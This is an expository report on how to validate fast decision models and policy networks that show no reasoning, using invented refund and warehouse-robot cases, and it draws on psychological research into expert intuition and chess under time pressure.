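# Validating learned policies that act fast and show no reasoning

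## What a fast learned policy is and what it means to validate one

In machine learning, a policy is a function that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A learned policy gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Some learned policies act in a fraction of a second and give no reasons. Examples include chess networks that choose a move without looking ahead, robot controllers that turn a camera image into a movement, and models that take a customer's complaint and return "billing, 97%". Validating a policy means gathering evidence that its actions are good enough for a stated use. Whoever has to approve one of these fast policies can't check its judgment in the usual way, by asking for the reasons behind it, and has to get most of the evidence from other sources.

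The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy π assigns to action a in situation s. The policies in this report are neural networks, and a forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A language model normally needs many forward passes to write a response, because each pass produces only one token (a word or a piece of one), which is added to the input for the next pass. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces token by token before its answer.

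To judge whether π is any good, we need to compare its actions with a base of experience, which is a record of past situations, the actions taken in them and what came of each, including the data that shaped the policy. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) describes a modest example. The model was meant to judge the relevance of incoming news stories for Zinner's newsletter, and this was fairly easy to check because the newsletter's software already sorted stories and kept the records.

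Outsiders often lack some of the information they need to validate a policy. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) could not rule out that its public test questions had leaked into the training data of Jev, a commercial model, because that data is not public. Bongard is a similar model whose parameters anyone can download, and the paper *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) at least describes the first stage of training, which used 3.75 million records with 27 million judgments.

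A record also helps only as far as new situations resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy encounters in use and those it was trained or tested on. For example, a shop may start to sell refurbished phones, and the complaints about them may be unlike any in last year's files. Or a supplier may switch from matt boxes to glossy ones, so that the robot's camera picks up reflections. In both cases, the policy still returns an action in the same format and at the same speed.

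### Speed, silence and reasoning

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished System 1, fast and intuitive judgment, from System 2, slow and deliberate reasoning. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that TypeSafe AI, the company that makes Jev, took the name "System One model" from this distinction. A person's System 1 judgment is quick, comes without reasons the person could report and, on the usual picture, involves no deliberation. The label is handy but a little misleading, because these properties go together in people but need not do so in a network.

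Speed is the time a policy takes to respond. Ding and colleagues measured a median of 36 milliseconds for short requests to Bongard on a single graphics card. We can infer little from that figure about the kind of calculation involved. A conventional chess program can try out moves and replies across thousands of positions in the same time, so a fast response isn't necessarily an intuitive one.

A system whose output shows no reasoning may still have reasoned in words. A language model may write pages of reasoning that its provider removes before delivering the answer, so the customer waits a long time and sees only the answer.

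A policy's output alone doesn't show whether the policy reasoned, because any reasoning would happen in the computation between input and output. Bongard's encoder (the half that reads the situation) and its decoder (the half that reads the question) have 34 layers each. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, which doesn't rule out intermediate conclusions. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which networks trained on sequences of Othello moves formed an internal representation of the board. Such a representation isn't in itself reasoning, but it contains much more information than the output shows.

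It is even less clear whether Jev reasons internally, because TypeSafe AI has not disclosed the underlying network and outsiders have to infer its design from how the service behaves. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev does better on calculation-heavy exam questions than on the rest of the same exam, but they could not explain why. We can therefore safely say that Jev shows no reasoning, but the claim that it does none is a guess.

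### Four kinds of system

A chess network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6, the highest probability might be on the bishop's retreat to a4, and a program without search plays that move. Ding and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ruoss and colleagues in which networks of this kind played at grandmaster level.

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The input might be a picture of a bin that holds a glass jar and two cartons, together with the words "pick up the jar". The output is a few numbers, such as 2 cm forward, 1 cm down, wrist 5 degrees clockwise, gripper open. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the policy runs again, several times a second, until the arm has picked up the jar or dropped it. One complete attempt, in a real or simulated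 environment, is called a rollout.

A decision model returns a choice, a score or a yes/no probability and generates no text. Jevals' explainer page *What is Jev?* (2026) reproduces a real request to one such model, Jev. The input was four questions and a support ticket from a customer whose third payout that week had bounced and who had two contractors to pay by Friday. Jev chose "billing" as the right team with a probability of 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. For the customer's level of frustration, it gave "Frustrated" a probability of 0.66 and returned an average level of 2.34. If "Calm" counts as 0 and "Angry" as 3, that average means nearly all the remaining probability was on "Angry".

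The remaining kind is a language model that has to answer at once. Deußer and colleagues set up two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, in this way. They switched off written reasoning, gave every permitted answer a one-token code (A, B, C, or Yes and No) and instructed the model to reply with the code only. Then they ran a single forward pass and read off the probability q of each code as the next token, without generating even that token. Some probability always goes to tokens that are not codes, so they divided by the total over the codes:

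p_i = q_i / Σ_j q_j

*Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) uses the example message "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." Suppose a language model is asked whether the customer wants a refund, and its raw probabilities are 0.93 for Yes and 0.05 for No (invented figures). The remaining 0.02 is on other tokens, so the normalized probability of Yes is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. In the actual runs, the median share of probability on valid codes was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, a language model under these instructions is a decision model.

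### The interface of decision models

TypeSafe AI announced Jev on 15 September 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, though the company's own post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, is dated the day before. In that post, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), sums up the design as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The state is whatever describes the situation, such as a message, a customer record or a log. The calling program sends it with one or more questions and fixes the possible answers in advance. *Introduction*, the opening page of TypeSafe AI's documentation, lists three question types, and Deußer and colleagues give the limits of these types.

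| Question type | What the caller supplies | What comes back | Example for a refund claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Up to 255 options | The selected option, a probability for each, a confidence value | Pay, refuse or pass to a clerk |
| Score | 2 to 10 ordered levels, each with a description | A probability for each level, their weighted average, a confidence value | How well the photo supports the claim |
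| Noul | A yes/no question or statement | The probability of "yes" | "The item arrived damaged" |

Willison (2026) reports in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes/no events. He also prefers the term "decision model" to "System One model". The confidence value adds no new information, because it is calculated from the top probability and the number of options. According to the formula that Deußer and colleagues take from Jev's documentation, a choice among K options with top probability p has confidence (Kp − 1)/(K − 1). For the ticket above, with four teams and a top probability of 0.97, the confidence is 0.96. If the four teams were equally likely, it would be zero.

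Jev's interface guarantees only that the answer comes from the list the caller supplied, which is narrower than Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate. The answer can still be wrong, and Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* adds that Jev may be misled by adversarial inputs or respond to the literal wording of a question and miss its meaning. Its answers can also contradict each other, because the model evaluates each question in isolation. Ding and colleagues found that Bongard, which has the same interface, was 44.8% accurate on questions turned into their logical opposites after the first stage of training, and only 71.1% accurate after a second stage meant to make answers more consistent.

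The interface also leaves much of the decision outside the model. In an example from Tom's Hardware, a program asks whether a customer wants a refund and goes ahead if the confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 85%. The company using the model sets that threshold. TypeSafe AI also advises callers to ask only "gut-check" questions, which a very knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and to split anything broader into parts and combine the answers in code. The policy that pays or refuses the refund is therefore the model together with the questions, thresholds and code around it, so testing the model alone validates only part of the policy.

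Other companies followed within weeks. OpenAI previewed its Decisions API on 29 September and opened it to everyone on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents it as a way to put questions with bounded answers to GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's language models. Its question types nearly copy TypeSafe AI's. In an example from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), the service can take a product photo and return the probability of visible damage, a choice between return, exchange and repair, and a severity score. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 2026), and the data-platform company Snowflake has a model with TypeSafe AI's three question types in private preview. Zinner also tried Perplexity Decider, Clef and Clef Flash. UA.News'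 *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, relaying TechCrunch, names Liquid's D1 Ultra and Base Lab's Elephant-1 as the leaders of two rankings.

The systems behind these interfaces vary widely. Ding and colleagues compare a dozen, including fully retrained language models, small add-ons to a language model, and a wrapper called OpenJev that reads its input again when the first answer is uncertain. Bongard accepts requests in TypeSafe AI's format, so a company could swap one model for the other without changing its code, but its evidence about the old model would not carry over to the new one.

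### Two running cases

This report uses two invented cases as worked examples. In the first, an online shop receives 10,000 refund claims a month, worth 40 euros on average. A decision model gets the customer's message, the order record and a photo, and returns the probability that the claim is valid. The shop's program pays claims above one threshold, refuses those below another and passes the rest to a clerk. A wrong payment costs the shop 40 euros, or much more if the claimant works out which claims get paid and tells others. A wrong refusal costs an honest customer 40 euros, and the shop may lose that customer.

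The shop learns about these errors late, and it hears about wrongly denied claims more often than wrongly paid ones. A customer whose valid claim was denied may appeal within days, dispute the charge with the bank weeks later, or never come back, in which case the shop learns nothing. A customer who was paid for a false claim has no reason to report it. Unless someone audits paid claims, the shop's records will therefore make the policy look stricter than it is.

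In the other case, a vision-language-action model controls a warehouse robot arm that picks up objects from a bin and sets them in boxes. A missed grasp wastes a few seconds. A broken jar is lost, and work stops while somebody sweeps up. If the arm hits a worker's hand, it causes an injury that no later correction can undo. Here the outcome is usually known within seconds, because a camera or a force sensor shows whether the gripper holds anything, but hairline cracks go unnoticed until the customer finds them.

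The cases also differ in how much time there is for a check. The refund model may respond in half a second, but a customer would hardly notice a ten-minute delay, so its speed saves money but isn't needed to meet a deadline. The arm has to produce each movement before the previous one ends.

### What validation covers

To "validate" can mean to check the policy as a whole, an action it is about to take, or an action it has already taken. Validating the whole refund policy means estimating how many of 10,000 similar claims it would wrongly pay or refuse, and deciding whether the shop can accept that many errors. For a single claim before payment, error rates are of limited help, because the shop wants to know whether this claim is one of the errors and has only the information available at that moment. After payment, the shop may have more evidence, such as a second claim with the same photo.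 But a good outcome doesn't show that the decision was good. If the policy pays a claim that nothing in the file supports, the decision was poor even if the customer happens to be honest.

How far a good overall success rate can replace checks on single actions depends on how much harm the errors do, which is why the definition of validation includes a stated use. Almeida argues that a model cannot automate a task if it gets the task right 95% of the time but doesn't indicate when it is wrong. This seems too strong. In the refund case, a 5% error rate on 10,000 claims a month means 500 errors, which lose about 20,000 euros. If a clerk costs 3 euros per claim, having one read every claim costs 30,000 euros. Automating without review is therefore cheaper if a wrong refusal is no worse than a wrong payment, though refused customers would dispute that assumption. For the arm, Almeida's objection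 holds if even a few of the errors involve people's hands.

It is also why a vendor's ranking cannot validate a model for the shop. Snowflake reports that its model had the highest score of 72 on 29 benchmarks, which were the ones from a larger set that its interface could run. That may be a reason to try the model, but the shop would still have to test it on the shop's own claims. AI Engineer makes the same point about Jev.

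Validation also differs from explanation, which is an account of why the policy returned the action it did. A rule that refuses every claim above 50 euros is easy to explain, but it is a bad rule. A chess network with a long record of wins against strong players has good evidence behind its moves even if nobody can say how it finds them. An explanation can help with validation. If the refund policy turns out to rely on the background of the photo, for example, the shop knows what to test next. But the explanation has to be true, and a plausible one is much easier to find. Jevals also gave the ticket about the bounced payouts to an ordinary language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and asked whether the customer needed a reply that day. The model wrote "Yes" and then mentioned the Friday deadline in brackets. The deadline is a sensible reason, but the model gave it after the answer, and that order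 doesn't show whether the deadline had anything to do with the "Yes".

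## How human experts judge without deliberating, and how they learn to

People also act well without being able to say why. An experienced driver slows for a bend at the right moment, and a nurse may sense that a baby is falling ill before a blood test shows it. Psychologists have studied judgments like these since the 1940s, often in chess, where game results show who is skilled. They still disagree about how experts make them, and each account suggests a different way to validate a judgment that comes without reasons.

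### From rules to intuition

The best-known account of how people learn to judge without deliberating is a five-stage model that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, first proposed in 1980. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with a student driver.

A novice driver learns rules based on features that anyone can recognise without having driven, such as the position of the speedometer needle. One rule is to shift to second gear when the needle points to 10. Such rules work badly on real roads, because the car stalls if the driver shifts too soon on a hill or with a heavy load.

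The advanced beginner has driven enough to notice things that no list of features captures, like the sound of an engine racing or straining. An instructor can teach these sounds only by pointing out examples. After that, the instructor can teach maxims ("shift up when the motor sounds like it is racing"), which mean little to somebody who has never heard an engine race.

More experience then makes driving harder for a while, because the driver knows of more things to attend to and can't yet tell which ones matter. The competent driver copes by choosing a plan, or "perspective", that makes a few things important and lets her ignore the rest. For example, as she leaves the freeway on a curved off-ramp, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and decides she is going too fast. Then she has to decide whether to ease off the accelerator, take her foot off it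 completely or brake. She had no rule for choosing the plan, so she feels responsible for the result. She is relieved if she gets round the bend and shaken if the car starts to skid.

The Dreyfus brothers believe that nobody gets beyond competence without this emotional involvement, because it strengthens the perspectives that worked and inhibits the ones that failed. They rely on Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees who stayed detached stopped improving. On this view, emotion acts roughly like the reward signal engineers use to train a policy by trial and error.

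A proficient driver no longer chooses how to see a situation. On a rainy day he feels that he is going too fast and only has to decide what to do about it. Dreyfus explains that the right response takes longer to learn than the right way of seeing a situation, because there are far more ways to respond to a situation than to see it.

An expert driver who is going too fast for a bend lifts her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount, without comparing alternatives. According to Dreyfus, her brain has gradually split situations that all looked like "too fast for this bend" into subclasses, each with its own response.

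Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, describe a sixth stage, mastery, for people who aren't satisfied with expertise. A developing master sometimes holds back their natural response, deliberately picks another way of seeing the situation, and accepts worse results while practising it. Their example is Dick Fosbury, who realised that the new deep foam mats allowed a high jumper to land on his back. A driver might spend weeks on a practice track learning to brake with the left foot, taking every bend more slowly while learning.

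### When the expert stops to think

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers used the term "deliberative rationality" for what experts do when they have time and a lot is at stake. The expert examines the intuition itself rather than going back to working out an answer from rules. Rousse and Dreyfus now prefer "perspectival deliberation", since the expert already has a perspective and is asking whether it is the right one.

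Sometimes an expert sees two perspectives on a situation. The expert then imagines where each would lead, compares the outcomes, and may ask a colleague. At other times the expert sees only one perspective, but something feels wrong. The expert then focuses on details that had seemed unimportant and waits to see whether the situation looks different. Suppose the driver on the off-ramp is about to brake and feels vaguely uneasy. She looks again at the dull shine on the road, which she had taken for rain, and sees that it is ice, which makes braking the wrong response.

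Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, was leading his crew uphill through tall grass with the fire gaining on them when he lit the grass in front of them and told everyone to lie down in the burnt patch. Rousse and Dreyfus propose that the grass had been a marginal nuisance to Dodge until he lost confidence in reaching the ridge, and that he then saw it as fuel he could remove. Nobody can verify this reconstruction. The episode also shows how hard it is to judge an intuition from outside. The crew had seconds to evaluate an order that came without reasons, and they concluded that Dodge had gone mad. He survived in the ashes, and thirteen of the others died.

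Deliberative rationality works as a check only if the expert notices that a check is needed. If a situation is so new that no intuition comes, the expert will know to slow down and fall back on rules. But sometimes an intuition comes and is wrong, and the expert may not notice. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of drivers who visit England or Japan from countries where traffic keeps to the right. The road looks familiar enough to trigger their usual responses, which may turn the car into oncoming traffic, so they have to keep reminding themselves to keep left. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, and that it is better to ask how predictable the environment is and whether the person had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

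### What the expert may have stored

The Dreyfus model describes what skilled action is like for the person doing it. Other researchers have tried to explain what an expert's memory contains and how it produces a response.

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, some of them world-class, to think aloud while choosing a move. According to the summary in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003), the best players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts did, but they got to the promising ones much sooner. De Groot estimated that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

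William Chase and Herbert Simon offered an explanation in 1973. They showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Their master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt and their beginner about 4, but the master's advantage almost vanished when the pieces stood on random squares, so he didn't have a better memory in general. Simons (2014) describes how the master put down groups of pieces that stood close together on the board, pausing for a couple of seconds after each group. Chase and Simon thought he remembered the position in these groups, which they called chunks.

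In their theory, a chunk in long-term memory is also linked to moves that tend to be good when it appears. If there is an open file (a column without pawns), for example, it may be worth moving a rook there. When the master recognises the chunk, the move comes to mind, so the master doesn't need to examine every alternative. Kahneman and Klein report Chase and Simon's estimate that a master has 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, and say that strong players need about ten years of serious play to acquire them.

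One objection to this theory is that a chunk of a few pieces seems too small to suggest a specific move. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment and found that masters used much larger chunks than the single master tested in 1973. They explained this with templates, which Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) describes as chunks that have grown into larger structures with slots. A template might contain the typical pawn formation of an opening and have a slot for the black bishop's square. The player recognises the formation at a glance and only has to fill in where the bishop is.

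Gobet also built a computer model, SEARCH, which shows that recognition and search can work together. Recognition happens repeatedly during look-ahead, because every imagined position can trigger further chunks and templates. With 150,000 chunks, a number meant to approximate a grandmaster's, templates generated 62% of the moves the model considered, chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%. The mix may be different in human players.

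Gordon Logan's 1988 instance theory explains fast judgment by memories of individual occasions and needs no patterns. Each time a person deals with a problem, memory stores a separate record, called an instance. When the problem returns, all the stored instances race each other and the slow method the person used at first, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The slow method will often beat a single instance, but if there are a hundred, at least one will probably come to mind very quickly.

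This leads to a formula for the response time RT after N encounters with the same problem:

RT = a + b·N^(−c)

Here a is the time that practice can't remove, such as the time to press a key, b is the time that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds, b = 1.6 seconds and c = 0.5, the person takes 2 seconds at the first encounter, 1.2 at the fourth, 0.8 at the sixteenth and 0.56 at the hundredth, so most of the gain comes early.

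We can derive the power of N from the race if we leave out the slow method. Suppose a single retrieval takes longer than t with probability exp(−(t/m)^k), where m sets the typical time and k the shape of the curve. The fastest of N independent retrievals takes longer than t only if all N of them do, which has probability exp(−N(t/m)^k). This is the same curve with m replaced by m·N^(−1/k), so the average time shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), and c equals 1/k. The spread of the response times should shrink at the same rate as the average, which experimenters can also test.

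Logan tested the theory with alphabet arithmetic, in which people say whether a statement like "A + 2 = C" is true. At first they count through the letters, so adding 5 takes longer than adding 2. In 1991 Logan and Stuart Klapp found that this difference disappeared with practice but came back with letters people hadn't practised. People had apparently memorised the answers rather than become much better at counting.

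In an older account, skills start as stated rules and end as automatic procedures. Paul Fitts distinguished three stages in the 1960s. In the cognitive stage the learner thinks about what to do, in the associative stage the learner eliminates errors, and in the autonomous stage the skill runs with little attention. John Anderson proposed a mechanism for this change in 1982. The learner first stores instructions as facts and has to recall and interpret them one at a time. Practice turns them into if-then rules that run without this recall, and merges rules that always follow one another. For a driver, "press the clutch", "move the lever" and "release the clutch" become a single procedure triggered by the sound of the engine. The driver may later forget the original instructions, which would explain why experts have trouble stating what they do.

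All of these accounts can explain why practice makes people fast, but they differ about new cases. If Anderson is right, the expert still follows rules and will handle a new case correctly as long as it meets a rule's conditions, whereas if Logan is right, the expert has nothing to go on unless the new case resembles an old one. Dreyfus rejects both rules and stored chunks as the explanation. He objected to a brain-activity study's claim that grandmasters were "retrieving chunks from expert memory", because the recordings showed a difference between amateurs and grandmasters but no retrieval. His objection is fair, but he has no recordings of holistic discrimination, his own explanation, either.

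### Taking the first action that works

Gary Klein studied people who have to decide quickly and get only one attempt. In 1986 he, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco published interviews with 26 commanders of firefighting crews, who had 23 years of experience on average. The interviews covered 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 decision points. At over 80% of these, the commander had recognised a typical situation and taken the action that was typical for it. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options at fewer than 12%. Kahneman and Klein recall that the team had expected commanders to compare just two options because there was so little time.

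Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how this works. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with smoke coming from the cellar windows. He recognises a cellar fire, and the first action that occurs to him is to send a crew down the inside stairs. He imagines carrying this out, which Klein calls mental simulation, and sees the crew on wooden stairs above the flames. So he changes the plan to send them through the outside cellar door, imagines that too, finds no problem, and gives the order. If he couldn't fix the first plan, he would drop it and test the next most plausible one the same way. He takes the first option that seems good enough, without ranking it against others.

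The fireground study has two limitations. The commanders described their decisions after the event, and people are often wrong about how they reached a decision. The counts also don't measure how well the commanders decided. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that research in this tradition usually identifies experts by the judgment of their peers, because firefighters have no equivalent of a chess rating.

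Sometimes an expert's intuition can be checked against a later test that doesn't depend on the expert's judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in intensive care for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers took them through specific incidents in detail and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and then taught the cues to beginners.

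Chess can be used to test whether a player's first idea is the best one. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, showed 34 players positions and had them choose a move quickly, list other candidates and then pick the best. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, report that those players generated about three moves on average, that quality fell from the first move to the third, and that players often kept their first move. Raab and colleagues then gave the same four positions to 92 somewhat weaker players. Their first moves were not clearly better than their later ones, but were no worse than the moves they chose after deliberating. Taking the first idea therefore seems to be a good policy only for people whose first ideas are already good.

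### The dispute over stages and search

Fernand Gobet wrote in 2018 that, for the Dreyfus brothers, experts neither search nor think analytically, a view he considered incompatible with the evidence on chess since de Groot. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this account a caricature. They pointed out that the claim in *Mind over Machine* is conditional: "When things are proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions". The book also describes deliberative rationality, in which a chess master examines sequences of moves and judges the resulting positions intuitively, so calculation is "in the service of intuition". Dreyfus had argued in 1982 that strong masters' calculations can't be crucial, since they still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

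In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) disputed Dreyfus's 2004 statement that in normal situations the expert "does not even think". Every think-aloud record in de Groot's book contains search, even those for a position that several players found similar to ones they knew. On abnormal situations, Gobet found the book contradictory, because one passage says that the expert's deliberation doesn't require calculation and another describes experts calculating.

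Gobet seems right that the book is inconsistent, and the revised version by Rousse and Dreyfus is clearer about when experts calculate. The word "normally" is a bigger problem, because if looking ahead is enough to show that the situation wasn't normal, no observation could count against the claim. De Groot's chess position avoids this circularity because it looked familiar, but he asked people to think aloud about their choice and gave them plenty of time, and the Dreyfus brothers agree that experts deliberate when time permits. Their claim can be tested properly only when experts have hardly any time.

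The evidence for five separate stages is thin. The brain-activity study compared only two groups, amateurs and grandmasters, so it can't show five stages. Rousse and Dreyfus also allow learners to mix the first two stages and experts to drop back to lower ones, so the stages are hard to refute. Logan's curve has no steps, although a smooth average could hide sudden jumps in individual learners. The starting point is also in doubt. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* covers an experiment by Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues on whether beginners rely on patterns or on calculating ahead, and attributes their early progress to patterns. If so, recognition begins well before the fourth stage. It is probably best to treat the stages as a useful description of what a learner is likely to struggle with next.

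### Chess with little time to think

Dreyfus had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers, which he heard at about one per second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. However, the experiment involved only one player and an unspecified number of games, and adding numbers may leave the visual imagination free to look a move or two ahead.

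Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used much more data, from three samples of blitz tournaments in which players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. So most of what makes some players better than others still helps them when they have almost no time for search. But the correlation only measures how players compare with one another, and it could be just as high if every player made twice as many mistakes in blitz.

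Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied how well one player performs with less time. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played matches against national teams, facing four to eight strong opponents at once, so he had only a fraction of the usual time for each move. Gobet and Simon judged his play "only slightly" weaker than in tournaments and concluded that recognition matters much more than looking ahead. Gobet later included four more matches and put Kasparov's median performance at 2682 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system.

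That was roughly 100 points below Kasparov's usual level. Whether this is a slight drop depends on the comparison. In the Elo system, a player who is d points stronger has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so Kasparov at his tournament level would score about 64% against the hurried Kasparov. The hurried Kasparov would still beat nearly everybody, but he would have ranked around tenth in the world. The middle half of the results also spanned about 200 points.

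Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) counted errors. They took games by top grandmasters from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, and classical games between the same players, and had a chess program find the blunders. A blunder was in general a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's best. Gobet gives their results:

| Condition | Time per move, on average | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
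|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without sight of the board | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst thought players made substantially more blunders in rapid games than in classical ones, and took this as evidence that search is important. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Players in rapid games had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or about 2 more in every 1,000 moves, and he argued that players who depended on search would have made many more. He also noted that the chess program of the time mostly caught gross tactical mistakes, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders.

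At these rates, a player who makes 40 moves per game blunders in about one game in five at the classical pace and slightly more than one in four at the rapid pace. Gobet's reading of where the skill comes from seems closer to the truth. But if each blunder broke a jar or crushed a finger, the one-third increase in blunders at the rapid pace would matter more than where the skill comes from.

Other studies also suggest that search is an important part of chess skill. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tested whether strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. Skill differences predicted results less well as time limits tightened, so slow thinking seems to matter at least as much to strong players. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) compared the move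 players first preferred with the one they chose after deliberation. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly with deliberation, on easy and hard problems alike. These were tactical problems, in which a concrete sequence of moves makes one move clearly best. Medvegy and colleagues likewise found that weaker players were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure. Fast judgment therefore has weak spots that can be identified in advance.

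### How an intuition could be checked

These accounts of human expertise are useful as hypotheses about what a fast judgment is based on, and each suggests something to examine. But a policy network may not have learned in any of these ways. It doesn't start from stated rules and practise until they become automatic, and a forward pass takes as long early in training as at the end.

If the judgment rests on stored instances, its reliability depends on those instances. A reviewer would look up the most similar past cases, count them, and check how they ended. When the shop's refund policy assigns 97% confidence to its decision on a claim for a refurbished phone, but no similar claim is on file, the claim should probably go to a clerk.

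Someone who relies on chunks and templates can go wrong when a situation matches a familiar pattern except for one decisive detail. A chess coach can test for this by moving a single pawn so that a standard sacrifice no longer works, then watching whether the student plays it anyway. An equivalent test for the robot arm might be a carton with the usual print but an open lid.

Anderson's account implies that the judge follows a rule, though perhaps no longer the one they were taught. The reviewer can guess the rule from the judge's behaviour and then test cases on either side of its boundary, such as otherwise identical refund claims for 49 and 51 euros.

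Klein's commanders check an action without asking where it came from. This approach suits the arm, because a sufficiently fast and accurate physics simulator could test a proposed grasp before the gripper closes. It suits refunds less well, because the consequences of a payment depend on what the claimant does next and whom they tell.

The Dreyfus model leaves a reviewer the least to inspect. If the distinctions an expert draws can't be broken down, the reasons the expert gives afterwards are reconstructions. The reviewer then has to rely on results or on a second judgment, either from another expert or from the same one after considering details that had seemed irrelevant. At Mann Gulch there was no time for a second judgment, and the results came too late to help the crew.

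The chess experiments also suggest checking the judge by giving it extra time on a sample of cases and seeing how often the answer changes and whether the new answer is better. A network that always answers in a single pass can't use extra time, so the second answer would have to come from a clerk, a search program or a model that reasons in writing. Judging by the chess results, the sample should include many cases in which the right answer depends on one concrete detail or sequence of events.

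## When a good record can justify trust without stated reasons

When a judge can't give reasons, the obvious substitute is a record of correct judgments. The value of that record depends on how the judge acquired it. While serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained confident in his judgments. He later called this the illusion of validity.

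### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, signs that reliably go with certain outcomes. The person must also have learned those cues through enough practice with prompt, clear feedback. The person doesn't have to be able to name the cues, just as a child can tell dogs from cats without knowing how.

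Burning buildings probably give early signs of collapse, so an experienced commander's bad feeling about a floor is worth acting on. Share prices are different, because if public information showed that a share was going to rise, traders would already have bid up its price. Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain, as in poker, where a skilled player loses many hands but finds the bets that pay in the long run.

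Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that forecasters predict the weather every day and know within 24 hours whether it rained. When the forecasters in one study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time, whereas people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time. Philip Tetlock's political experts also had plenty of experience, but their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

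Kahneman and Klein distrust confidence because it often depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good the information is. If a refund claim comes with a message, a photo caption and a follow-up email that all agree, a clerk may feel surer with each one, even though all three come from the claimant. The shop can measure whether a model's stated probability is any more reliable than a person's feeling of confidence.

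Experts can also be skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. In their example, auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may know what a company is worth without knowing where its share price is going. Both the experts and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

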